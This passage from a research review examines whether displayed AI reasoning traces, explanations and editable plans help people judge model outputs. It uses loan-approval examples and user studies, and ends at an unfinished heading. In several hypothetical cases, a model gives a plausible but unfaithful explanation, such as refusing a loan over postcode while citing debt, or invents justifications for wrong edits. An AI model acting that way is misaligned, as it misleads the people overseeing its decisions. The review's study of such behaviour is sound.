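It is also unclear how much interaction contributed to the improvement. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, listed the problem's key facts and figures, and gave each variable its own colour, while the plain text format did none of this. The highlighted text and the graph also revealed the solution one step at a time, but people did about as well with the code format, which did not. A fixed page with the same list and colours might have helped just as much, but the researchers did not test one.

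They took the idea of colour-coding from *HoT* (highlighted chain of thought) by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), which had less encouraging results. In HoT, the model first repeats the question and marks its key facts, then marks where its answer uses each one. The software gives matching marks the same colour, so the reader can trace a fact in the answer back to the question. With highlights, people took 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62 and were better at recognising right answers, but they also found wrong answers more convincing.

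Time pressure may have led these people to treat the colours as a sign of quality instead of using them to check the answer. The highlighting also comes from the model, so if the model misses a fact in the question, it may leave that fact unmarked, and a reader who follows the colours may miss it too.

Some ways of structuring the reasoning may make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. They kept only problems that the model solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the reasoning traces. The 50 participants preferred the plans and subproblems, but were better at finding errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With the formats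 they preferred, they also more often reported errors in traces that had none. They trusted those formats highly and showed little willingness to verify them.

This may be consistent with the result for the graph, because the mathematics interfaces rearranged the same steps, whereas a request for a plan changes what the model writes. A plan gives the reader more text to check, and it can be sensible even if the model makes a mistake carrying it out. The comparison has gaps. For example, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the six formats for factual questions.

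### Judging answers to problems too hard to solve

Undergraduates can usually solve school mathematics problems themselves, so Palod and colleagues wanted to test people on problems they couldn't solve. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person judged eight of a model's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

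The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the raw trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, or an explanation by another model told to argue that the answer was correct. The last group saw an explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

The paper does not report sensitivity or response bias, but its figures for precision and recall are enough to calculate them. Recall is the hit rate, H, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right, the false alarm rate is:

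**F = H × (1 − precision) / precision**

For the raw trace, H is 0.760 and precision is 0.579, so F = 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 0.553. In the table below, accuracy and H come from the paper, while F, d′ and c are this report's calculations.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
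| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw the raw trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and hardly any more wrong ones. The trace did make people readier to accept answers, but they told right answers from wrong ones about as well with it as with the two-sided explanation. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

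The researchers also write that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. A second set of acceptance rates in the paper, which differs slightly from the one used here, contradicts this. In that set, people who saw the summary also did better on both measures, accepting 66.0% of the right answers and 51.0% of the wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. Using that set changes some d′ values slightly but not the order of the five conditions.

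The paper's significance tests compare the two-sided explanation with each of the other conditions. Accuracy was significantly lower with the answer alone (p = 0.032) but did not differ significantly with the raw trace (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933). People accepted wrong answers significantly less often with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one (p = 0.017). On this measure, the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly from the trace (p = 0.139) or the answer alone (p = 0.156). The researchers made 15 such comparisons, and the difference in accuracy would no longer be significant after a standard correction for just the four accuracy comparisons.

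The experiment was too small to rank the conditions. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If we treat these judgements as independent, each d′ in the table has a margin of error of about ±0.36. It is therefore unclear whether traces or two-sided explanations help even a little.

The tie in accuracy between the trace and the two-sided explanation also depends on the model being right half the time. At the rates in the table, if the model were right 80% of the time, the trace group would score about 70% and the two-sided group 65%. If it were right 20% of the time, the trace group would score about 51% and the two-sided group about 56%.

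People who could not solve a problem may still have learned something from the trace, because a confused trace can be a warning. They said that 56% of the traces had helped them understand how the model got its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers that came with these traces and were correct 56% of the time. When they said a trace had not helped, they accepted 36% of the answers and were correct 67% of the time. A summary may remove the hesitations and false starts that make people suspicious, which could explain why sensitivity was lower with the summary than with the trace, if the difference is real.

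The one-sided explanation got the best ratings for helpfulness, with 83% of responses favourable, but it also led people to accept the most wrong answers. The model that wrote it had instructions to defend the answer whether or not it was right. The two-sided explanation got 72% favourable responses, but its objections could be speculative. For the calculus problem, where the answer was right, one objection was that part of the integral could be miscalculated as −1 instead of 1. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the model made that mistake.

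### When the user knows something the model does not

A trace can also mislead someone who knows enough to overrule the model. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined who should be hired and gave the most weight to personality fit, but the model was not given that rating.

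Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 20 candidates without the personality rating and 20 with it. They judged each candidate once alone and again after seeing the model's recommendation. Before the second set, the researchers told them the model did not have the personality rating. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a short paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

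| Average result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the model, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Once people had the extra rating, they agreed with the model significantly more often if they saw reasoning of either length, and the rating improved their accuracy significantly less. Everyone had made a decision before seeing the recommendation, so failing to think independently first does not explain this.

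The loss was fairly small, at two or three points out of 18, and every group made much better decisions with the rating than without it. A smaller gain also does not necessarily mean a worse final result. When people and the model had the same information, the model was the better judge, so showing its reasoning improved accuracy slightly. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started from higher accuracy, which explains part of the difference in gains.

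The researchers in this experiment had a model turn the raw trace into a short first-person story that ended in a clear decision, and people read that story instead of the trace. For the longer version, they asked for three reasons supporting the decision. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions like "difficult to decide". The text was therefore closer to a summary or a one-sided explanation, and the result may not apply to a trace that still contains the model's doubts.

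Checking the steps would not have protected these people. In the paper's example, the model recommends against a candidate with low education and medium experience. It cites a past candidate with the same experience and much better education whom the company did not hire. Readers could confirm this from the ten past decisions. But the reasoning omits personality fit, and readers would notice that only by asking which relevant facts are missing.

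### Steps the user can check

A readable trace should help most when someone doesn't already know the answer but can recognise a bad step. Noticing that a subtraction is wrong takes less knowledge than solving the whole problem. People who already know the answer can compare it with the model's, and reading the reasoning may only add a risk that they abandon the right answer.

Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it, and the results partly fit this account:

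| What people said about the problem | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, raw trace |
|---|---:|---:|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% |

The trace seems to have helped people who thought they might be able to solve the problem, and even people who said they could not solve it at all, but to have hurt those who thought they knew the answer. Those who said they could not solve it may still have been able to check some of the steps, or they may have relied on how confused the trace looked. These differences could also be due to chance, because dividing groups of 25 people in this way leaves few judgements in some of the subgroups.

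Whether a user can check a step depends partly on what else is on the screen. The students who checked school mathematics with the interactive formats had the facts of the problem next to the reasoning. A loan officer could have the applicant's file next to the trace in the same way. She can confirm with a calculator that $1,350 is 45% of $3,000, look up the 40% limit in the bank's rules and ask the lender about the car loan. But she can't check a claim in the trace that people in the applicant's trade often default without the bank's records.

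Each time she finds a faulty step, she still has to work out whether correcting it changes the recommendation. If the file overstated the applicant's monthly payments by $50, the correct figure would be $1,300, or 43% of income, and the bank's rule would still require a refusal. Removing the $250 car loan matters because it brings his payments below the limit.

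## Editing a model's reasoning or plan

An officer who spots the old car loan in a model's reasoning can edit the reasoning directly if the software allows it. After the model writes its steps, the officer changes, deletes or adds one, and the model continues from the revised text. This can work because a language model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own earlier steps. Some tools also delete everything after the edit, since the later steps may repeat the mistake.

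Suppose she replaces "The file still lists it, so I'll count it" with "The lender confirms that he has paid off the car loan, so I'll leave it out." The model continues from her correction and reaches a different answer: "Payments are then $1,100 on $3,000, or 37%. The limit is 40%. Approve."

The model might instead continue, "His debt is too high for this loan. Refuse." The application file still lists payments of $1,350, and the model may have based its answer on the file rather than the edited step. Or it may have refused for a reason it never wrote down, such as the applicant's postcode. Correcting the file as well would help her tell these explanations apart.

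### How often an edit changes the answer

Whether a model uses an edited step depends partly on whether it can solve the problem without that step. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open models a puzzle in which four letters swap places among four boxes. The models wrote down the boxes' contents after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these lines with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models gave the answer implied by the wrong line 16–18% of the time, and the largest ones tested did so 97–100% of the time. Without written steps, even the capable models could only guess on puzzles with four or more swaps, so they had little besides those steps to rely on.

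In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited models' reasoning steps in tasks where the models could sometimes reach the answer another way. In each task, a fixed rule determined the answer from the steps. The table shows how often the two largest models' answers matched their steps before and after the edits.

| Task | What the researchers edited | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, after | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, after |
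|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist of points earned | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| Checking claims | Answers to smaller questions | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
| Checking statements about a table | Query to run on the table | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
| Predicting a program's output | Values at each step of the program | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

In the grading task, an edit worked as intended. A smaller model had given a student 6 points out of 8 because it ticked too many items on the checklist. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two ticks, the model gave 2 points. In the programming task, Qwen3-235B usually did not follow the edit, probably because it could work out the output directly from the program.

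Telling models to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth had mixed results. Having the model pass the steps to a separate tool that calculated the answer worked much better, nearly eliminating the problem in most of the cases tested. A bank could do the same with its 40% limit by having an ordinary program add up the payments and apply the rule.

Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. This is a bad sign for users, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers could correct only steps that a model had got wrong, and those may have come from harder cases.

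### What a changed answer shows

Even when an edit changes the answer, the original trace may have been unfaithful. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of his postcode but wrote about his debt as a plausible reason. If the officer changes the debt figure in the trace from 45% to 37%, the model may still switch to approval, because approval fits the revised text. The switch shows that the model responds to her edit, but not that the debt figure caused the original refusal.

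In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared two ways of testing how much a model's written steps contribute to its answer. They gave Qwen3-4B questions that required it to look up a chain of invented facts and write down each result. When they edited a written result, the final answer changed to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step had a different result. The final answer changed to the one implied by that result in 76.9% of cases, which suggests that text edits overstate how much a model's own steps contribute. Part of the gap may come from the replacement method, because even replacing the internal activity for the underlying fact changed only 83% of answers.

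The answer may also change by chance, since a model can produce different text each time it runs. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) point out that a difference between two continuations does not prove that the edit caused it. The officer would need to compare several continuations with the edit and several without.

A user's edit may not reach the model. According to Conklin and North, OpenAI's API hides the reasoning text, and DeepSeek's ignores earlier reasoning sent back to it unless the request also gives the model tools to use. A claim deleted from the screen may also remain in earlier answers or summaries.

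Their proposed workspace is meant to help with such copies by letting users revise a passage, continue the conversation on a new branch and see which later material might depend on the original. The prototype supports viewing and navigation, but edits that affect the model's later answers are still only proposed. They plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows raw reasoning, using both correct and incorrect advice.

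### Supplying a fact or finding a mistake

A user can improve a model's answer by supplying missing information or by spotting a mistake. The evidence is better for supplying information, although much of it comes from simulated users and people's own ratings.

In *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a second model with access to the right answers simulated the user. It pointed out the first serious mistake in each response and suggested a fix. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma 3 4B initially answered 5.6% correctly. After repeated corrections, it had solved 53.2% of the questions when the fixes were edited into its response, but only 27.0% when they were sent as follow-up messages. Edits also worked better than messages when they removed a mistake without correcting it.

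In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on difficult science and mathematics problems, mostly with simulated users working from reference solutions. One round of edits raised the share of problems solved from 54% to 75%, while one round of dialogue raised it to 65%. They warn that a model may also follow a wrong correction and invent a justification for it. In Xin's puzzle, models returned to the right arrangement after a wrong edit at most 6% of the time.

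These experiments show that models can use good corrections, but real users have to come up with those corrections themselves. Pang and colleagues studied 16 people using Hippo, the tool that displays reasoning as an editable tree. Each person considered one personal dilemma with Hippo and another with the reasoning shown as editable plain text. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money.

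On a seven-point scale, people rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text. They also felt more aware of the model's assumptions and more confident about their decision, but not significantly more satisfied with the response. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. Both versions allowed editing, so the study tested Hippo's tree and its requests for clarification, not the value of editing itself.

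All the participants answered when Hippo asked them for information, but they rarely edited the tree unprompted. One participant said they could edit the plain text version but didn't "know where to start". Another told Hippo that the friend in the dilemma tended to "gaslight a little", and was pleased when the response took this into account. Pang and colleagues found some evidence that people can supply useful context when a tool asks for it, but they did not test whether typing the same details into the original question would have worked just as well.

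Earlier work had also found that editable steps make people feel more in control. In *AI Chains* (2021), participants tried two systems and rated their control higher when they could edit a series of linked steps than when they used a single prompt. They also made more changes by hand with the linked steps, while with the single prompt they often just reran the model. Choi and colleagues found that experts were more satisfied with the results and less tired when they edited summaries directly than when they sent follow-up messages.

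In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested whether people could find mistakes in a model's reasoning. Eighty people each checked the model's solutions to four school mathematics problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. If they thought a solution was wrong, they gave feedback on the step they thought was faulty, and the model regenerated the rest. One group saw ordinary reasoning, and the other saw self-contained steps with links between them.

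| Result | Ordinary reasoning | Structured steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Judged correctly whether the first solution was right | 68% | 62% |
| Recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 of 43 people | 13 of 37 people |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among those people | 60% | 36% |

People found the structured steps significantly more useful and easier to use, but they did not judge or correct solutions significantly better. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit. More than half the participants never recognised a wrong solution, so being able to correct one did not help them. Both groups could give feedback, so the experiment does not show whether editing helps.

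### Editing and supervising an assistant's plan

Some assistants write a plan before they act so that the user can change it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), for example, the user edits the steps directly or by sending a message, then presses a button to start. People tend to like such tools. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports that 24 people rated their collaboration with a spreadsheet assistant more highly when they could plan with it first. Of the 16 people who tried the editable coding plans in *Waypoint* (2026), 15 said these gave them a better idea than the alternative did of what the assistant would do. They were also more willing to let it carry out the plan on its own, which is an improvement only if the plan is good.

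*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured the quality of the plans, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5, and whether the assistant completed the tasks correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the assistant's plan, another could supervise each action as the assistant carried out the plan, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulation, and three of the original plans were faulty.

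The table compares people who could only edit the plan with people who could do neither. The trust figures come from the second group.

| Task | Quality of original plan | People who trusted it | Average quality after editing | Right result without editing | Right result with editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
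| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing helped with the currency task. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. Some people noticed this and split the step, but most did not, even though a tutorial had explained the rule.

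Across all four groups, editing significantly lowered the quality of the repair plan and of all three good plans. The good plans already had the highest possible rating, so edits could only lower it or leave it the same. But editing sometimes did real harm, as people who could edit the alarm plan also got the right result significantly less often. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is much older than today's models. A newer model would probably write fewer faulty plans, so users would have fewer mistakes to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

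Supervising the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, the only task in which it significantly improved the result. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could reject its choice, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. Averaged over all six tasks, the share ranged from 47% for people who could only edit the plan to 56% for people who could both edit the plan and supervise the actions, with no significant difference between the groups.

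People's trust in a plan was barely related to its quality. Those who could neither edit nor supervise trusted the faulty plans 86% of the time and the good ones 87% of the time. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06. He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between a plan's quality and whether people's trust in it was justified. However, a high correlation is expected when people trust nearly every plan, because they will be right about the good ones and wrong about the faulty ones. Being able to edit the plans did not help people judge them, since their trust or distrust was justified about half the time in every group.

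Participants had no private information to add, because the assistant had the same task descriptions. The experiment therefore tested whether they could find mistakes, and they seldom did. Someone planning her own holiday might improve a plan by adding that she can't walk far or has already seen Kyoto. Magentic-UI's designers expect planning together to help with such vague requests, but He and colleagues' tasks could not test that.

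## Plausibility checks and validation

A model's explanation can make sense without describing what the model did, and even an explanation that does both can accompany a wrong recommendation. A loan officer who finds that the explanation makes sense has therefore not necessarily checked the recommendation, though she may feel that she has.

| Does the explanation make sense? | Does it describe what the model did? | Is the output right? | Example |
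|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The model refuses an applicant because his payments are 45% of his income, and gives that reason. The figure includes a car loan that he has paid off. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model refuses an applicant because of his postcode but cites his high debt. He would have defaulted. |
| Yes | No | No | The model refuses his neighbour in the same way. She would have repaid. |
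| No | Yes | Yes | The model approves an applicant partly because he applied before 7 a.m., and gives that reason. Early applicants do tend to repay, and so would he. |
| No | No | Yes | A chat layer garbles a sound approval and says that the applicant qualifies because his debts are high. |

In the first case, the explanation is faithful but the prediction is wrong, a combination that *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out is possible for language models. A more detailed account of the model's reasoning would help the officer only if it led her to find out about the car loan. In the second case, the false explanation does no immediate harm because the refusal is right, but it hides the flaw that causes the wrong refusal in the third. In the last two cases, an officer would be wrong to override the model because its explanation seemed odd.

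Much of the research on this subject starts from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind. The paper also argues that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. On this view, people who rate explanations are rating plausibility, even when asked to rate faithfulness.

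An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model reached its answers. The example is extreme, but it shows that plausibility can help people when right answers tend to come with more convincing explanations than wrong ones.

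Researchers can test faithfulness by running the model, but different tests may give different results. Suppose a model refuses loans to anyone who has too much debt or has recently missed a payment. An applicant has both problems, but the explanation mentions only his debts. One common test keeps the high debts and removes everything else. The model still refuses, so the explanation passes. Another test removes the high debts and keeps everything else. The explanation fails this test because the model still refuses him for the missed payment. A loan officer who reads the explanation would be right to conclude that his debts were enough for a refusal, but wrong to conclude that he would have got the loan with lower debts.

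In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and argue that what people take an explanation to mean also matters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, apply a similar idea to American lenders, which must send rejected applicants a notice giving the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine one bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons and conclude that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices made in the method but does not settle others.

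### How much a check should change the user's mind

The strength of a check depends on how much more often right outputs pass it than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

**Likelihood ratio = P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)**

The officer can use it to update the odds that a recommendation is right, which are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

**Odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio**

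If a model is right 80% of the time, the odds that a recommendation is right start at 0.80 / 0.20, or 4. Suppose the officer finds the explanation reasonable for 95% of right recommendations and 85% of wrong ones. This plausibility check has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so a pass raises the odds to about 4.47, or a probability of 0.82. If an independent check instead passes 90% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, its likelihood ratio is 4.5, and a pass raises the odds from 4 to 18, or a probability of 0.95.

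The same calculation with 100 recommendations also shows what happens after a failure.

| Result for 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations | Plausibility check | Independent check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right recommendations that pass | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 17 | 4 |
| Chance of being right after a pass | 76 of 93 (82%) | 72 of 76 (95%) |
| Right recommendations that fail | 4 | 8 |
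| Wrong recommendations that fail | 3 | 16 |
| Chance of being right after a failure | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

If the officer accepts every recommendation that passes the plausibility check and reverses every one that fails, she makes 79 right decisions, one fewer than if she had followed the model every time. This is because a recommendation that seems unreasonable to her is still more likely to be right than wrong. The same policy with the independent check gives her 88 right decisions, even though more of the right recommendations fail it.

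These pass rates are invented, but results from Palod and colleagues suggest how much evidence a person's acceptance provides when they can't solve the problem themselves. Half of the answers in that experiment were right, so the odds started at 1. The likelihood ratio of a person's acceptance is therefore the share of accepted answers that were right divided by the share that were wrong. It was 1.1 for people who saw only the answer, 1.3 with a summary of the reasoning or a one-sided explanation, and 1.4 with the raw trace or a two-sided explanation. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability that an accepted answer is right to about 82%, and 1.4 would raise it to about 85%. Both results are much closer to that of the plausibility check than to that of the independent check.

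### Why asking again adds little

If the officer asks the model the same question again and gets the same answer, she may treat the repetition as further evidence. She can multiply the likelihood ratios of two checks only if passing the first makes an output no more likely to pass the second, among right outputs and among wrong ones. Otherwise, the ratio for the second check has to take the first into account:

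**P(passes second | right, passed first) / P(passes second | wrong, passed first)**

Suppose she runs the plausibility check five times, asking the model to justify its recommendation again each time. If the checks were independent, five passes would raise the probability from 80% to about 87%. But a model that counted the old car loan will probably count it again, because it reads the same file each time. If every recommendation that passes the first check also passes the other four, those four passes have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at the 82% it reached after the first pass.

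Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, provide evidence of this problem. They planted errors in written reasoning about moral situations and had models look for them. In one test, they ran the same check five times on each piece of reasoning. It identified contradictions every time, but a single run identified missing steps only 28.4% of the time. Five independent runs at that rate would find about 81% of the missing steps at least once:

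**1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 0.81**

Together, the five runs found only 42% of them. Every run missed the rest, so a user who saw five clean results would have had little reason to feel safer than after one.

Changing the question helped much more. The check found 31% of missing steps with a general question about errors and 79% with a question that listed the kinds of error to look for. With the list, it still raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result rose from about 1.2 to 3.8. A question specifically about missing steps found 90% of them but raised false alarms on half of sound reasoning, which made a clean result slightly more informative than with the list and an alarm much less informative.

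An answer can even be less likely to be right if the model repeats it when challenged. In Saadat and Nemzer's tests, 66.5% of GPT-5.2's first answers were right, but only 50% of the answers it kept after being asked "Are you sure?" were right. The second figure assumes that when GPT-5.2 was wrong both times, it gave the same wrong answer.

Asking a different model removes some, but not all, of the causes that could make both answers wrong. The second model may have been trained on much of the same text, and if the officer gives it the same file, its input will include the same car loan. Similarly, two colleagues who both consult one outdated credit report do not provide independent confirmation.

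### What makes a check validation

A check counts as validation only if a wrong output is likely to fail it. Confirming that a refusal mentions a reason the bank accepts is a poor check because the model can nearly always supply one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example of a check that could have failed. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then gave its capital, Austin. To test this, they replaced the internal activity associated with Texas with activity associated with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement would probably not have had this effect if the explanation had been wrong. This test validated the explanation of how the model reached its answer,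 but a user would validate the answer itself by looking up the capital of Texas.

Validation also needs evidence that the explanation did not influence. An officer who reads that an applicant has too much debt and then searches his file for signs of debt will probably find some, whether or not the refusal is right. If she asks the lender for a list of his open loans instead, the reply does not depend on what the model wrote.

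The user must also be able to carry out the check. An officer who has to decide this afternoon can't use a record that takes a week to arrive. A user who can't carry out the check has only her impression of whether it would succeed.

The table applies these conditions to common actions, using the application with the paid-off car loan as the example. The last column shows which kind of check each action usually is, though this can change depending on what the user knows.

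| Action | Would it reveal the mistake? | What it usually amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the reasoning | Only if the text mentions that the loan was due to end | A plausibility check |
| Making a what-if edit | No, unless she already knows the correct payments | A plausibility check, or validation if she knows how the output should respond |
| Asking the model again | Probably not, because it reads the same file | A plausibility check |
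| Recalculating | No, because $1,350 really is 45% of $3,000 | Validation of the arithmetic |
| Opening the source | Yes, if the source is the lender's current record and not the old file | Validation of the facts |
| Comparing with a known outcome | No, because this applicant's outcome is still unknown | Validation of the model's past performance |

A check can validate a claim only if it could have shown the claim to be wrong. Recalculating would expose a false percentage but not a false payment figure. By comparing past recommendations with what borrowers went on to do, the officer can learn how often the model is right and use that as the starting odds for the next application, but she can't learn whether that application is one of the exceptions.

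Checking a source that the model chose is also less independent than it looks. The source may support the model's claim while a document the model didn't cite contradicts it. An officer who looks for the lender's record herself avoids this problem.

### How people judge explanations

In the main part of their study, Park and colleagues showed 800 people one moral situation each, with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

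| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Likelihood ratio when a person reports no error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 2.5 |

The last column, calculated from the first, compares sound reasoning with each kind of flaw to measure how well people checked the reasoning, not the verdict. People who read the reasoning caught many contradictions and invented details, which a reader can point to, but they overlooked about 60% of the missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models wrote without any planted errors.

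People seem to have based their trust largely on whether they agreed with the verdict, as the correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82. People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23, while those who noticed an error gave it only 1.99. But the trust question asked whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, so some correlation with agreement is natural. The study also doesn't show that agreeing made people less careful, because finding an error may have made them agree less.

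People also reported an error more often when the reasoning used hedged words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4% of the time) than when it used confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5%). Their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these rates appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound and reporting an error was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, whether or not it also made them worse at spotting real ones.

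In the moral situations, people had no outside record to check and little to judge by except the text and their own opinions. People may be more critical in tasks with clear answers, but explanations can still lead them to rely too much on the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce overreliance, but only if people noticed them.

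### What leads people to override a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding whether to follow a model. Half used census details to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone and then saw them again with the model's predictions, ten of which were right.

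Three kinds of intuition led people to override the model. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer. One participant believed that truck drivers earned well and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used their knowledge of particular features to criticize the explanation, for example for giving too little weight to age. A third group relied on their ideas about what such models can't do.

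People without a strong opinion looked more closely at the explanation, but often only to find a reason to reject it. One participant, who knew little about the occupation, studied the feature attributions for a long time, said, "Doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and relied on the model. Another saw the model predict "professor" with medical words highlighted, thought of a medical professor, and accepted the prediction. People willing to fill in gaps like this can make sense of many wrong predictions, and so are more likely to accept them.

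As a different kind of explanation, the same people also saw the two most similar cases from the model's training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. People overrelied on the model when they saw feature attributions, and did no better than they had alone. They overrelied less with the similar cases and did better than either people or the model alone. Copying the similar cases' true answers would have given only 63% accuracy for income and 60% for professions, so people must have used them more selectively.

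This fits the idea that people need evidence from outside the model's own account, since the true answers came from real records. But it is not strong evidence that similar cases work in general, because the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual.

### Whether people can recognise a false account

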